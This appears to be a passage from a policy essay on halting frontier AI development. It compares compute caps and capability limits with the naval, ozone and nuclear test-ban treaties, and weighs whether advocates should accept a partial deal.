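A compute cap resembles the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers because companies could build right up to it and compete in other ways. Unlike the naval limits, a cap is a single number, so it is the halt best suited to the ozone treaty's procedure, in which scheduled cuts go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them. The cap could be lowered this way every few months.

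Reviews every four years would be far too slow. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold between reviews, and at tenfold a year it falls 10,000-fold. Developed countries stopped using CFCs nine years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Over nine years, even the threefold rate would cut the computation needed nearly 20,000-fold. An AI treaty that widened at the speed of the Montreal Protocol, the most successful historical case, would therefore fail. The United States and China would also be unlikely to let other countries outvote them. Each would have a veto under the MIRI draft treaty, much like the original members of the 1963 test ban.

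Capability limits raise a different problem because their supporters mostly want a procedure for loosening them. OpenAI's shared limits would rise as safeguards improved, and the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end once the new department had set its rules. The ozone treaty's members could tighten it when the evidence worsened. A capability limit would also need a rule for tightening, such as an automatic cut in the permitted level after a serious incident. The British bill comes closer to this, since ministers could add new dangerous skills to its list without a new act of Parliament.

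A halt on frontier AI would already be broad, so the history of narrow bans matters to its supporters mainly as a guide to achieving the halt itself. Companies could still sell existing models and build narrow tools, which would be something like a substitute for frontier development, but investors would see it as a much poorer replacement than a new refrigerant was for CFCs.

Private ownership makes an AI halt harder to widen than a nuclear test ban. The governments that signed the 1963 test ban ran their own test programs and could stop them with an order. A government that tightened an AI halt would have to overrule some of the world's richest companies, which could spend years lobbying against each step. Chemical companies had less reason to fight tighter limits on CFCs because they had replacements to sell.

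### Whether to accept a partial deal

Many people who work on AI want governments to start by building the means to slow it down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help develop a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not have to agree on when a slowdown should happen to make this request. By an early count, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026), the signers included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff and just over 3% of OpenAI's.

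The AI Futures Project also favors slowing down over a permanent ban. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its researchers do not think people can prevent it altogether. Gary Marcus thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a government agency for AI. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because it "clearly goes too far." A proposal's broader half can therefore drive away allies who would have accepted a smaller step.

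Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments "need to act now to prohibit superintelligence," without waiting for "another warning shot." This is a narrow ban, but ControlAI's British draft shows how it could widen, because the draft's rules on precursors would restrict systems much weaker than superintelligence. Miotti seeks agreement on the danger that most people accept and puts the broader restrictions in the same law.

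Others think it is a mistake to ask for less than a full stop. Leahy and Gabe criticize people who tell them privately that "it would be great if AGI progress stopped," then campaign for something milder because they consider a stop infeasible. These people fear they would lose credibility by making an extreme demand, so they decide to "be tactical" in what they say. If enough advocates do this, officials will underestimate how many experts want a halt, and a halt will remain infeasible partly because so few people ask for it.

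MIRI's leaders refuse to settle for less than a full halt because of how great they think the danger is. *The Problem*, their statement of the case, says that if governments do not halt development, "human extinction is the default outcome." On that view, a partial deal that delayed extinction by a year would be worth having only if people used the year to get a full halt. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that safety researchers could make good use of the time, has more reason to accept the deal.

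Both sides can cite the history of the nuclear test ban. In early 1959, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests but allowing underground ones until governments had settled the question of verification. He worried about how a full ban would affect American weapons. A narrow ban can therefore appeal to people who want the forbidden activity to continue in another form, which is a good reason to be suspicious when AI companies propose limits on themselves.

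But holding out for a comprehensive ban also delayed a limited one. Eisenhower offered the Soviets a limited ban in April 1959, and they rejected it because they wanted a comprehensive one. They accepted a similar deal four years later. In the meantime the moratorium collapsed, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. It is also unclear whether the 1963 treaty took the place of a full ban, since negotiators had already failed for years to agree on one.

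A campaigner can accept a partial deal and still say publicly that it is not enough, which would meet much of Leahy and Gabe's objection. It then matters a great deal whether the deal creates institutions that later agreements can use. The 1963 treaty was easy to sign because it avoided inspections, so it gave later negotiators no inspection system to build on. The 1987 ozone treaty required only modest cuts but created a system of reports, expert reviews and binding votes. For AI, a high compute cap with a register of chips and working inspections would be a more useful first step than a superintelligence ban with neither, because governments could use the same register and inspectors to enforce a stricter limit later.
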